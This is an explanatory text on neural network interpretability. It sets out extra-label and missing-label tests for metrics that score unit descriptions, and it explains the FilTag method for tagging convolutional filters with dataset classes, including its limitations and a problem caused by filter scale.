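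Two proposed tests can check any method of scoring descriptions of units. Both start from a correct description and a list of the images it applies to. The extra labels test doubles the list by adding random images, which imitates a description that is too general. The missing labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates a description that is too specific. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both cases.

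For example, suppose that a unit responds strongly to 20 of 10,000 photographs, and that these are exactly the ones showing a snail. The extra labels test would label 40 photographs "snail", and the missing labels test only 10:

| Scoring method | Correct (20) | Extra labels (40) | Missing labels (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating images that have the label | 100% | 100% | 50% |
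| Share of labelled images that activate the unit strongly | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of all images where label and unit agree | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Overlap (images with both, divided by images with either) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The first row is the usual check of top-activating images, and extra labels don't affect it. The second row doesn't detect missing labels. The third barely changes in either test, because the thousands of photographs without snails neither have the label nor activate the unit. The overlap is the only measure that clearly falls in both tests.

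The two-choice task has a similar weakness. Suppose a participant uses the 40 extra labels to choose between a photograph that excites the unit and a random one that doesn't. The first always has the label and the second almost never does, so the participant would be right 99.9% of the time even though their description covers twice as many images as it should. Oikarinen and colleagues class the 2023 experiment with AUC, a statistical measure that fails the extra labels test for this reason. A high score on the two-choice task therefore shows that people have a roughly right idea of a unit, but that idea may be much too broad.

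Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scoring methods on real vision and language models and on simulated units. Five passed both tests: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity and two measures that combine the first two rows of the table. Correlation was also the best at picking the right description for units whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer.

Correlation passed the extra labels test when the images were a random sample, but failed it when half of them were top-activating images. Chiaburu and colleagues use this kind of half-and-half sample in their automatic scoring of features, so their scores may be too high for general descriptions. They also found that common measures of feature interpretability mostly disagree, which is a good reason not to rely on any single one.

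Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, and checking it can take a lot of labeling. The labeled images must include some that do not excite the unit, and if a unit responds to one image in 500, a random sample must be large to include many that do. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to judge descriptions and warns that these workers often make mistakes. The workers may also prefer simple descriptions to more accurate ones that require expert knowledge.

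### Labelling filters with classes

A cheaper way to describe a filter is to use the labels a dataset already has. FilTag, which Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Pass the labelled images through the network and scale the responses in each layer to between 0 and 1.
2. Average each feature map to get one number per filter and image.
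3. Average these numbers over all the images of a class.
4. For each class, find the filters in the layer with the highest averages and tag them with the class's name.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this to VGG-16 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they used each class to tag only its top filter in the last convolutional layer, one filter received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander". All three animals can be yellow and black, so the filter probably responds to that pattern. Without the salamander, the obvious guess would be "birds". Another filter was tagged "table lamp", "lampshade" and "yurt", which share a trapezoidal shape. They looked through 100 filters and judged that the tags had something in common in 88% of cases.

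Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the tags match the network's behaviour on new images. For 80% of the images, the correct class was among the 50 most common tags of the strongly activated filters, compared with 5% expected for 50 random classes. But for this result they had tagged a quarter of the filters in a layer with each class, so each filter had 250 tags on average. They acknowledge that more tags make a filter harder to interpret, and the readable examples come from a different set of tags than the 80% result.

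FilTag has the advantage of using every image of a class instead of a handful of extreme ones. Its main limitation, which Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that class names don't name parts such as ears, wings or legs. A person has to infer "yellow and black" from the names of the three animals, with the same risk of error as when looking at photographs. The tags can also be too specific, since a filter for yellow and black might respond just as strongly to a striped scarf that belongs to no class.

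A less obvious problem is that FilTag compares the strength of different filters. Here are invented averages for two filters and three classes:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Filter B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If we tag the filter with the highest average for each class, filter A gets all three tags even though it hardly distinguishes between the classes, and the filter that responds to dogs, filter B, gets none. Filter A's higher averages may be meaningless, since they could come from the arbitrary scale of the weights. Dividing each filter's averages by its own overall average would remove the effect of scale, and filter B would then get the tag "dog".
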